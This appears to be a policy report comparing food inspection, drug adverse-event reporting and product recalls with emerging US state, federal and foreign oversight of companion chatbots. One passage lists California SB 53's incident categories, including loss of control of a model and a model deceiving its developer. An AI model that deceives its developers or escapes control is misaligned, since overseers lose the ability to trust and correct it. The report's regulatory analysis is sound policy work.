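# Food inspection, product recalls and drug-safety reporting as models for overseeing consumer chatbots

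## How food, drugs and household goods are overseen after sale

Post-market oversight means finding and correcting hazards in products that people already use. For food, this is done mainly through inspections. Drug companies must report harms that follow the use of their medicines, and makers of household goods may have to repair dangerous products or take them back. Consumer chatbots developed largely outside these arrangements, and several researchers now want to bring them in. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI that borrows from medicine and transport. Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, calls for a power to recall chatbots that simulate companionship. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, also recommend reporting harms after release, arguing that even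 perfectly designed safety rules would not prevent every serious harm.

### Companion chatbots and general assistants

A companion chatbot is an AI system that gives human-like replies and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. The California Legislature's *CA SB243*, a 2025 statute, defines the term similarly but adds that the system must be capable of meeting a user's social needs. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users. The statute excludes some products, including bots used only for customer service, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025).

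The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its maker calls it, so it includes some general assistants. Character.AI and Replika openly offer companionship. OpenAI and Google offer ChatGPT and Gemini as general assistants for writing, searching and homework, but people confide in those too. Bernstein notes that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI now have companion features.

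The best measure of the overlap is a May 2026 poll reported in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The poll classed 27% of American adult internet users as "AI companion users". Of these, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 64% had used Gemini, against 8% for Character.AI. These figures cover use for any purpose, so they do not prove that these users did their confiding on ChatGPT. Still, a rule that covered only apps sold as companions would probably miss most use of chatbots for companionship.

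### How many people use them

In February 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots and 24% used them daily, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Weekly use of any AI platform rose from 52% of adults in February to 65% in May, according to figures from the polling firm Edison Research reported in PPC Land's *65% of Americans now use AI weekly* (2026). Edison probably counts more products as AI than Pew does, because its February figure for weekly use is higher than Pew's for any chatbot use.

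Young people use chatbots more. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), published in October, reports that 77% of teenagers have used AI in their free time and 47% do so at least weekly. Most popular chatbots have a minimum age of 13, yet more than a third of nine-year-olds have used one. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90% of 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 had used a chatbot, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026).

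Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on wording. The Elon poll counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Two-thirds of the companion users it counted had sought entertainment, and only 20% had turned to AI when lonely. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) is based on a question about "companion apps", a phrase that respondents may have read broadly. For teenagers, the best-known figure comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), but that survey's definition also included ChatGPT and Claude, as Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) points out. Narrower questions produced lower figures in *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) and in Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens*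 (2026).

| Survey | Date | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% of adults |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% of adults |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026 | At least one of seven social or personal uses | 27% of adult internet users |
| Verasight | May 2026 | Ever trying an AI companion app | 35% of adults |
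| McClain and colleagues | Autumn 2025 | Getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% of ages 13 to 17 |
| Common Sense Media | Mar 2026 | Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI | 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 |
| Common Sense Media | Spring 2025 | Ever using an AI companion, broadly defined | Nearly 3 in 4 of ages 13 to 17 |

Twenty percent of adults under 30 seek emotional support from chatbots, twice the average, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

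The spread is a practical problem for regulators, who can't turn a count of harms into a rate without knowing how many people used the product or how often. Suppose an agency received 1,000 reports in a year of serious harm to adults from companion use. Edison's figures imply about 270 million American adults, so the rate would be about 93 reports per million users with Pew's 4% and about 11 with Verasight's 35%.

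### The three older systems

Food inspection has the longest history. Congress passed a national meat inspection law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described Chicago's packing houses. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture still work inside American slaughterhouses, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covers most other food factories and local health departments cover restaurants. Inspections may follow a complaint or an outbreak, but they may also be routine. A 2011 law requires inspections at least every three years for high-risk American food facilities and at least every five years for the rest. Many inspections are unannounced. Officials can enter, take samples, demand certain records, detain suspect food and in serious cases stop a business from selling. Large buyers such as supermarkets often also require a third-party audit, in which an outside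 firm examines the supplier. The supplier usually chooses and pays the auditor.

Two disasters shaped the rules for medicines. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in poisonous diethylene glycol. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than a hundred people died, many of them children. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and authorised factory inspections. The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from 1957. Pregnant women took it for nausea, and more than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up its approval in the United States, but the scandal pushed Congress to pass the 1962 amendments, which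 required companies to prove that a drug worked and to tell the FDA about harms discovered after approval.

That second duty belongs to pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. It relies on reports of adverse events, which are harms that follow use of a product, whether or not the product caused them. American drug companies must report the adverse events they learn of, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. A report that does not come from a planned study is called a spontaneous report. FDA staff search the reports for a signal, a pattern that suggests a new hazard and calls for investigation. Depending on what they find, the agency can require a new warning or further study, or withdraw its approval. Gailmard and colleagues break any such system into six choices, all still undecided for chatbots: which events count, what a report contains,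 who files it, how soon, who sees it, and what penalties or protections encourage people to file.

The system for household goods was a response to widespread injuries rather than a single catastrophe. In 1970 a national commission estimated that consumer products injured 20 million Americans at home each year and killed 30,000, and two years later Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Most toasters and toys need no government approval before sale, so the commission's work starts when something goes wrong. It learns of problems from hospital injury records, customer complaints and companies, which must report promptly once they learn of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. The usual remedy is a recall, the removal or repair of a product already in consumers' hands. The commission can order a company to repair or replace a product or refund its price, though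 it seldom needs to. Bernstein observes that most recalls across industries are voluntary and argues that the power to order them is useful even when unused, because it gives companies a reason to test carefully before launch.

Bernstein points out that American law has long required proof of safety before drugs and medical devices are sold, but has required nothing comparable for information technology. In this respect, chatbots are more like toasters than medicines. A new medicine comes with years of trial data, while a new chatbot has had only the testing its operator chose or a particular law required, so more problems are left to find through oversight after release.

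### Where a chatbot differs from a physical product

A recall notice for infant formula lists a lot number, and every tin in that lot came off the same production line. A chatbot's replies have no equivalent of a lot because the model generates each one anew. An official who has read a hundred conversations has seen only a sample of its behaviour and can't be sure what it will do in the next one. Other companies may also adapt the same underlying model for their own services, and Gailmard and colleagues warn that such changes can weaken its safety features. A fault found in one service might therefore be present in many others or in none of them.

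Updates can quickly make test findings about a chatbot out of date. A tablet keeps the formula that the regulator approved, but a chatbot's operator can replace the model, or rewrite the hidden instructions that steer it, overnight and under the same product name. A test from March may therefore describe a version that nobody can use in April. California's Adam's Law uses the term "substantial modification" for an update that materially changes a companion chatbot's functionality or performance. An advantage of frequent updating is that an operator can respond to a fault by restoring an earlier version of the model or settings, known as a rollback, without having to collect a product from users.

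Users also shape how their chatbots behave. In the Elon poll, 28% of companion users had given their bot instructions on how to treat them, and 16% had customised its personality. Many services also carry information from one conversation to the next. An inspector using a new account may therefore never see how a chatbot behaves with a lonely user after six months.

Most chatbots run on the operator's own servers, so the operator can switch one off for everyone within minutes. Withdrawing Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937 was far harder, and the FDA sent almost its entire field staff to track down some 240 gallons bottle by bottle. Models that people download and run themselves are the exception, because no one can recall every copy. But regulators depend more on the company when they investigate a chatbot than when they investigate a physical product. They can buy a toy and break it in a laboratory,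 whereas with a chatbot they see only what the service shows them that day and whatever records they can get from the operator. Withdrawal may also hurt users in a way that losing a household appliance does not. In a survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), 38% of companion users said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI.

Finally, a chatbot conversation normally leaves a transcript, which is an advantage over medicine, where a doctor sees the injury and has to reconstruct what the patient took, when and with what else. The transcript records exactly what the user and the chatbot said, but it may contain nothing about what the user did after closing the app. Transcripts are also unusually private, and any power to read them has to take that into account. In the Elon poll, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other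 people, and only 31% had much trust that their conversations were confidential.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

In medicine, policymakers have often prioritised randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the science of evaluating AI is too immature for a similar approach, and that policy should draw on a wider range of evidence, including the history of other industries. That is reasonable, provided policymakers use each kind of evidence only for the questions it is suited to.

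Legal texts establish what an official may demand and what a company must do, but not whether anyone complies. An individual case report can establish that a harm occurred and, with a transcript, much of how it unfolded, but the cause is harder to establish. Doctors in Germany and Australia identified thalidomide as the cause of limb malformations from small numbers of cases because the malformations were otherwise so rare, whereas suicide, delusion and loneliness were common before chatbots existed. Case reports also miss whatever people keep to themselves. According to Common Sense Media, only 33% of children who said a chatbot had shown them something that was not OK or not meant for their age had told a trusted adult.

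Pooled statistics from reports, surveys or large sets of chat logs can show how often something happens and to whom. They can point to a possible problem, but they rarely establish its cause. The JED Foundation found that young people who use AI when in distress report poorer mental health and more past suicidal thoughts and attempts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show whether AI use contributes to the distress or whether distressed young people turn to AI.

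Direct observation shows what a product or firm does when someone checks. An inspector can do the checking, or a tester can use the service as an ordinary customer would, without telling the company. To find out whether checking changes anything, researchers need controlled experiments in which they vary, for example, how often inspectors visit or who pays the auditor, and compare the results. Actual product withdrawals provide evidence of how quickly a product disappears, who keeps using it and what its users lose. Cost figures show how much money and staff a regulatory power requires and who pays. Judging whether the money is well spent also requires an estimate of the harm the power prevents.

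## What the law now requires of chatbot companies

American chatbot law is mostly state law, and much of it has not taken effect yet. Legislators in 37 states introduced nearly 126 chatbot-specific bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The laws that passed mostly require operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial, protect children and respond to talk of suicide. They give officials few of the powers that food and drug inspectors hold. California's two statutes are among the most detailed, and one of them covers what a company must do when a child dies.

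### SB 243 and the annual count

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Its official text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the service must refer them to a hotline or other crisis service. From July 2027, each operator must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols. The office must post data from these reports online.

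A referral count on its own is hard to interpret. It rises when more users are in distress, when the service gains users, and when the operator sets its software to show a hotline number more readily. A low count could mean that few users are at risk or that the software misses most of those who are. The statute does not require operators to report the number of users or conversations, so readers of the published data cannot calculate a referral rate from it. It also limits the report to the listed items, so an operator has no place in it to state that a user has died.

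Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, but the statute does not define the phrase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes this ambiguity and warns that operators may have to monitor and store sensitive conversations to comply. An earlier draft required third-party audits, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

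### Adam's Law before and after launch

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Its authors named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what they describe as coaching by ChatGPT. The bill had passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

The legislative tracking site GovBuddy carries the enacted text of *SB 1119* (2026). Beginning in July 2027, the law requires operators that admit children to assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy, and illegal discrimination. It must also describe the testing methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify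 doing so. After the assessment, operators must take and document reasonable measures against the risks they found.

This assessment resembles the testing a drug company does before launch, except that no outside party has to approve the result. The law does not require the operator to file the assessment with the state. The operator must publish a child safety policy, but only at a "high level".

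Much also depends on what counts as a substantial modification. The law sets no numerical threshold, and the operator first judges whether a change qualifies. Switching to a new model would almost certainly count. If rewriting the hidden instructions made the chatbot more flattering, the operator might argue that only the tone had changed.

For users under 18, the law also sets something close to a product standard. By default, a chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications, and a child may use it for no more than an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. Independent audits of compliance start by 2029.

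Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, but its replacement duties begin only on 1 July 2027. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, and Adam's Law sets no later date for the deletion, so the old rules will probably end on 1 January 2027. Unless legislators correct this, from then until July operators will apparently have no duty under either statute to remind children to take breaks.

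Adam's Law creates two channels for reports of harm. From July 2027, operators must let third parties, such as teachers or relatives, report child-safety incidents directly to them. The Attorney General must set up a separate complaint system for consumers by 1 January 2028. The press release from the bill's three authors describes an incident reporting mechanism "overseen by the Attorney General", but the enacted text does not put the operators' own channels under state supervision, so a company may keep the reports it receives to itself.

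The final law omits three provisions from an earlier version that would have made more information available. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, describes a mechanism through which the public could also read other people's reports. Researchers could have studied anonymised audit data, and the Attorney General would have published an annual report.

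### What an operator must do after a child's death

From July 2027, an operator that knows a child user has died or seriously self-harmed must also notify a parent as soon as practicable, unless it has already done so. It must keep any record of a conversation that indicates serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in an exportable form. During that time it may not delete the child's account.

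No clause requires the operator to tell the state about a death. The Attorney General will receive summaries of the audits, but these need only cover policies, safeguards and internal controls. The yearly report under SB 243 contains referral counts and protocols. State officials would therefore learn of a death only if a parent complained or sued, a journalist reported it, or the company chose to tell them. By contrast, an American drug company that learns of a serious and unexpected adverse event must report it to the FDA within 15 days, even if it doubts that the drug was responsible.

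Even the duty to parents applies only when an operator knows of the death or self-harm "based on the child user's conversations with the companion chatbot". This could mean that the operator learned of the death from the conversations, so a newspaper story might not trigger the duty. It could also mean that the conversations led to the death, so a company might avoid the duty by denying any connection. The provision doesn't cover adults or the users of any operator that bars children, including a child who gets past its age check.

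The preserved records could still matter a great deal, because a parent may request a child's personal information under California's privacy law and a transcript is often the best evidence of what happened. But families cannot sue under Adam's Law over a failure to preserve records. It allows private suits only over the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and similar protections. Public prosecutors can enforce the whole law and may seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could therefore cost a company up to $50 million. The Attorney General can also ask a court for an injunction.

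### The other state laws

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The other nine, in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington, take effect in 2027.

All twelve require operators to tell users that they are talking to AI and to maintain a protocol for suicidal users. All except New York and Rhode Island add protections for minors. Colorado and Georgia also require operators to estimate users' ages, though Georgia requires this only where the effort is proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. Several states forbid operators from presenting a chatbot as a licensed mental health professional.

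Connecticut bars a company from offering minors a companion chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Most other states require only reasonable measures to prevent such interactions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's governor vetoed a bill with a similar test in 2025 because he feared it would amount to a total ban for minors. His objection has some merit, since a chatbot can generate almost anything and few operators could rule out a harmful reply.

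The crisis protocols also differ in quality. Oregon requires operators to use clinical best practices in deciding how a chatbot responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts. California and Colorado both require evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. Tobey and colleagues overlook those two statutes when they name Hawaii as the only state besides Oregon whose law refers even indirectly to clinical practice.

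### Colorado's proposed rules

Colorado comes closest to a working system of state oversight. Its Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires operators to report annually to the Attorney General, who may add any metrics needed to judge whether their safeguards work. The Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that the office decided to write rules because the act gives little detail about these reports.

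The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would fix the main weakness of California's count by requiring operators to report the total number of conversations alongside the number of crisis referrals. If two services each issued 10,000 referrals, the first over 100 million conversations and the second over 10 million, readers could see that the second had a rate ten times higher.

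Operators would also report what share of their referrals went to users who had expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. This measures false alarms, not missed cases, so a chatbot that recognised only one suicidal user in a hundred could still score 100% if it never sent a referral by mistake. The draft partly addresses this by requiring operators to explain how they find and measure failures to detect people at risk.

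It would still be impossible to calculate a rate per user for the largest services, because operators would place themselves in one of five size bands, and the top band covers every service with more than 10 million monthly users. A service with 11 million users would be in the same band as one with 500 million. The draft also appears to contain a drafting error, because the first report would be due on 1 July 2027 but would cover all of 2027.

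The state could ask an operator to verify any part of its report, and the operator would have 30 days to produce documents, records or a demonstration. This is the closest these state rules come to an inspection, although a restaurant gets far less time to prepare for one.

Businesses and consumer groups both objected to the rules at the October hearing. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained that a revised draft of 6 October kept the January start date. The department had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw replied that the promise does not bind the state, asked for at least twelve months to comply, and noted that the department had published no quantitative estimate of the costs. The Electronic Privacy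 Information Center (EPIC) and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

A company can avoid every duty above if its product falls outside the legal definition. California's definition depends on what a system can do. New York's depends more on how it behaves, such as whether it retains information about a user between sessions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment*. Eichen explains in *chatbot laws coming to a state near you* that Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any conversational AI service that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation. Tobey and colleagues put Connecticut in this broad group too.

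Technology companies have worked to narrow these definitions. In September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reported that companies were trying to write state safety rules that would exempt some of their key products. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found an exception for web applications in similar bills in five of the six states it examined, and warned that this could exempt Google and Meta. Such an exception would matter because many more companion users in the Elon University poll had used Google's Gemini than Character.AI.

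In California, OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots, then dropped it after other advocates objected to its content and the process. Legislators took up many of the same ideas in SB 1119. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill's duties burdensome and too prescriptive. Another group argued that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

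General assistants are hard to write rules for, whatever the companies' motives. A rule for every conversational system may burden a homework tutor that poses little risk of emotional dependence, while one limited to products marketed as companions would leave general assistants out. Colorado's draft sensibly addresses one part of this problem with a test based on whether any consumer can use a supposed business tool and how its maker markets it.

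### Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

Two pending federal bills would set national rules. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from providing companion chatbots to minors. It had not reached the Senate floor when ABA Journal's *State Regulation* described it. The bill defines a companion chatbot by whether a company designed or marketed it to simulate companionship, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the ban does not apply. The CHAT Act, introduced a month earlier, would require age verification, parental consent and alerts to parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts. As introduced, neither bill would require a company to report a death to a federal agency.

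Broader child-safety bills have moved further. The House approved a package on 29 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). On 5 August a Senate committee advanced four proposals that address chatbots as well as addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators considered the House package "toothless". Hagen's *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (2026) noted that the two chambers still had to reconcile their versions.

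Congress might also weaken the state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would override state AI laws. How much of Adam's Law stayed in force would depend on the bill's final wording.

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission's founding statute already allows the agency (FTC) to order companies to answer questions even when it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 the FTC sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test companion chatbots for harm before and after release, make money from engagement and enforce age limits. The FTC can use these orders to obtain records that no outside tester could. But they are a single request to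 seven companies and do not create a continuing duty to report new harms.

### Why the incident-reporting laws mostly miss companion harms

Several AI laws require companies to report incidents to governments, but lawmakers wrote them with other dangers in mind. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares three of these laws.

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest definition. Its "serious incidents" include those that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to health, which could cover a suicide after months of chatbot conversations. Article 73 gives a company 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. However, it applies only to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or control access to essential services. The high-risk list doesn't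 mention companionship. It does include emotion recognition, but the act defines this as drawing on biometric data, so a chatbot that infers sadness from typed words would not qualify.

Article 73 will also start later than planned. Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

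Article 55, in a different part of the act, requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. This duty has applied since August 2025, so providers might have to report a death involving ChatGPT or Gemini. The maker of a small companion app that pays to use another company's model would not have to report anything under that article, and the model's provider might never learn of a death involving the app.

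California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers much rarer events. Sidhu and colleagues list its four kinds of "critical safety incident": death or injury caused by theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by loss of control of a model; and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. The law uses "catastrophic" only for events such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of a critical safety incident.

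One teenager's suicide fits none of these categories. Fifty-one separate suicides might not fit either, because they would not be a single incident. Sidhu and colleagues say that how to count harm one model causes across many people is an unsolved problem in defining incidents. Medicine avoids this problem by collecting each case separately and looking for patterns afterwards.

### Australia and China

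Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can demand information from individual companies. In October 2025 it sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot providers, including Character Technologies, asking how they protected children from sexual content and encouragement of self-harm. A company that ignores such a notice risks fines of up to A$825,000 a day. As with the FTC's orders, companies have to report only what the regulator asks about.

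China's Cyberspace Administration published more interventionist draft measures in December 2025. A provider would have to assess safety when it launched a human-like chatbot, made a major change to it, or reached a million registered users. It would have to submit the report to provincial officials, whereas a California operator keeps its own report. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide, a human employee would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft would also require chatbots to uphold official political values, and an agency with broad powers over what chatbots say can use those powers for censorship as well as safety.

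### Whether a chatbot is a product

Most of the older oversight systems apply to products, and companies have argued that a chatbot is a service or a form of expression. The leading American decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as weak age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations.

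The ruling is significant, but it came before any trial, does not bind other courts, and will not be appealed because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. It also concerns only liability, meaning who pays after an injury. It does not bring chatbots under the Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose founding statute covers "articles" sold to consumers. The commission has not treated a stand-alone chatbot as an article.

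European law is clearer because the revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can seek compensation for death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Manufacturers remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates. The directive could therefore give companies a strong financial reason to monitor their chatbots, although it does not require them to report harms to a regulator. Separate laws give EU governments the power to withdraw a model.

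### Inspections without a warrant

An American state that sent inspectors into chatbot companies would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business turned away a federal workplace-safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court ruled for the owner, but it allowed agencies to get warrants for routine inspections without suspecting a particular company of wrongdoing, as long as they select the company under a neutral plan. An agency can also get the warrant without telling the company first.

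*New York v. Burger* (1987), which arose from a police search of a Brooklyn junkyard, confirmed an exception to the warrant requirement for inspections of "closely regulated" industries. The exception applies if the government has a substantial interest, surprise is necessary for the regulatory scheme to work, and the statute properly limits the timing and scope of inspections. Several lower courts have applied it to food and drug companies.

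Chatbot companies would probably not qualify as closely regulated. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. The Court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify even though they needed licences and had to follow hygiene rules, so a new licence for chatbot companies might not create an exception either.

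These rulings restrict regulators less in practice than they appear to. The *Patel* decision still allows officials to demand business records, provided the company can ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty. Colorado's 30-day period leaves time for that review. The most useful evidence about a chatbot is in its logs and replies, so a surprise visit to an office would add less than it does at a slaughterhouse. A tester who opens an ordinary account generally needs no warrant, because the tester sees only what the company offers the public.

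### The free-speech objection

Companies also argue that chatbot laws violate the First Amendment by regulating speech or forcing companies to speak. The *Garcia* judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive information. The case settled before a higher court decided the question.

The objection is a serious one for risk assessments. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California blocked a requirement that online businesses assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The court found the requirement likely unconstitutional because it made companies express opinions about speech and act as censors for the state. Operators could use the same argument against Adam's Law. Supporters can reply that the new law concerns harms such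 as injury and invasion of privacy, and that a chatbot's words come from the operator's own product, not from other members of the public.

That reply works better for some duties than for others. Unlike a ban on excessive praise, a duty to count referrals, preserve a transcript or report a death does not directly regulate what a chatbot may say. Courts have also long allowed governments to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The reporting powers that drug regulators rely on may therefore be easier to defend for chatbots than many of the content rules legislators have already passed.

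### Powers compared

The table gives the main American powers in simplified form. The chatbot column includes Colorado's proposed rules and California duties that have not yet taken effect.

| Power | Food | Drugs | Consumer goods | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Not for most foods | FDA must approve new drugs | Not for most goods | None; California operators must assess risks to children from July 2027 |
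| Entry to premises | Yes, often unannounced | Yes | Yes, at factories and warehouses | None in the California or Colorado texts |
| Access to records | Certain safety records | Production and safety records | Records needed to check compliance | Colorado draft allows 30 days to respond; FTC can order answers |
| Company reports of harm or hazard | Seriously hazardous food within 24 hours | Serious, unexpected adverse events within 15 days | Possible substantial hazards within 24 hours | Annual totals in California and Colorado; no duty in California to report a death |
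| Public complaints to government | Yes | Yes | Yes | California system due by January 2028 |
| Removal from the market | FDA can order a recall | FDA can withdraw approval | Commission can order a recall after a hearing | California's Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction |

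## Reports of individual harm

Drug regulators start with reports about individual patients, and they have spent decades working out what those reports must contain and how far to trust them. An annual total of crisis referrals does not show what happened to any one chatbot user.

### From patient to regulator

Suppose a woman starts a new arthritis drug and is in hospital two weeks later with severe liver damage. In the United States, she or her doctor may report this to the manufacturer or to the FDA, which also accepts voluntary reports from relatives and lawyers. The federal rule *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR) requires manufacturers to review every adverse event they learn of, from any source.

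A valid report needs four things: a patient, a reporter, a suspect medicine and an adverse event. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), the European edition of an international standard, requires the patient and reporter to be "identifiable", which means only that they are real people. The patient's age or sex is enough, but a social media username is not. A claim that "twenty patients" fell ill does not count until the company can connect the event to a particular person.

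The company then has 15 calendar days to tell the FDA if the event is both serious and unexpected. An event is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors may also judge other important events serious. An event is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. If the arthritis drug's label mentions only raised liver enzymes, the woman's liver damage is unexpected as well as serious. If her doctor phones the company on 3 March with all four elements, the report is due by 18 March.

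The company must also investigate, and it has another 15 days to report anything new. It sends less urgent reports to the FDA every quarter for the first three years after approval and annually after that. The company must keep its records for 10 years. If it fails to keep records and report, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval.

The "unexpected" test would not work for chatbots, because they currently have no label listing known harms. An operator could argue that a user's suicide was expected because newspapers had covered such deaths. Legislators could make operators publish a list of known harms, but it would be simpler to require prompt reports of every death or serious injury that a user, relative or clinician links to a chatbot.

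A full drug report gives the patient's age, sex, weight and medical history, the dose and dates of treatment, any other medicines, test results and a short narrative. A code replaces the patient's name. Coders translate the description into standard terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, so that a search for liver failure finds cases however reporters worded them. The dictionary has terms for suicide and delusion, but these describe what happened to a person. A reporting system for chatbots would also need terms for what the chatbot did, such as agreeing with a delusion or giving information about suicide methods.

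The reports go into a database, and FDA slides put the total at about 24 million since 1969. In March 2026 the agency launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to bring together reports on medicines, devices, food, cosmetics and tobacco. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that the launch did not change what companies must submit.

### Judging whether the drug was responsible

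Filing a report is not an admission by the company that its drug caused the harm, and the federal rule expressly lets it deny this. Assessors look first at timing, then at whether the event eased when the patient stopped the drug (dechallenge) and whether it returned when the patient took it again (rechallenge). The American report has a field for dechallenge and another for rechallenge. Assessors also look for alternative causes, such as another illness or medicine.

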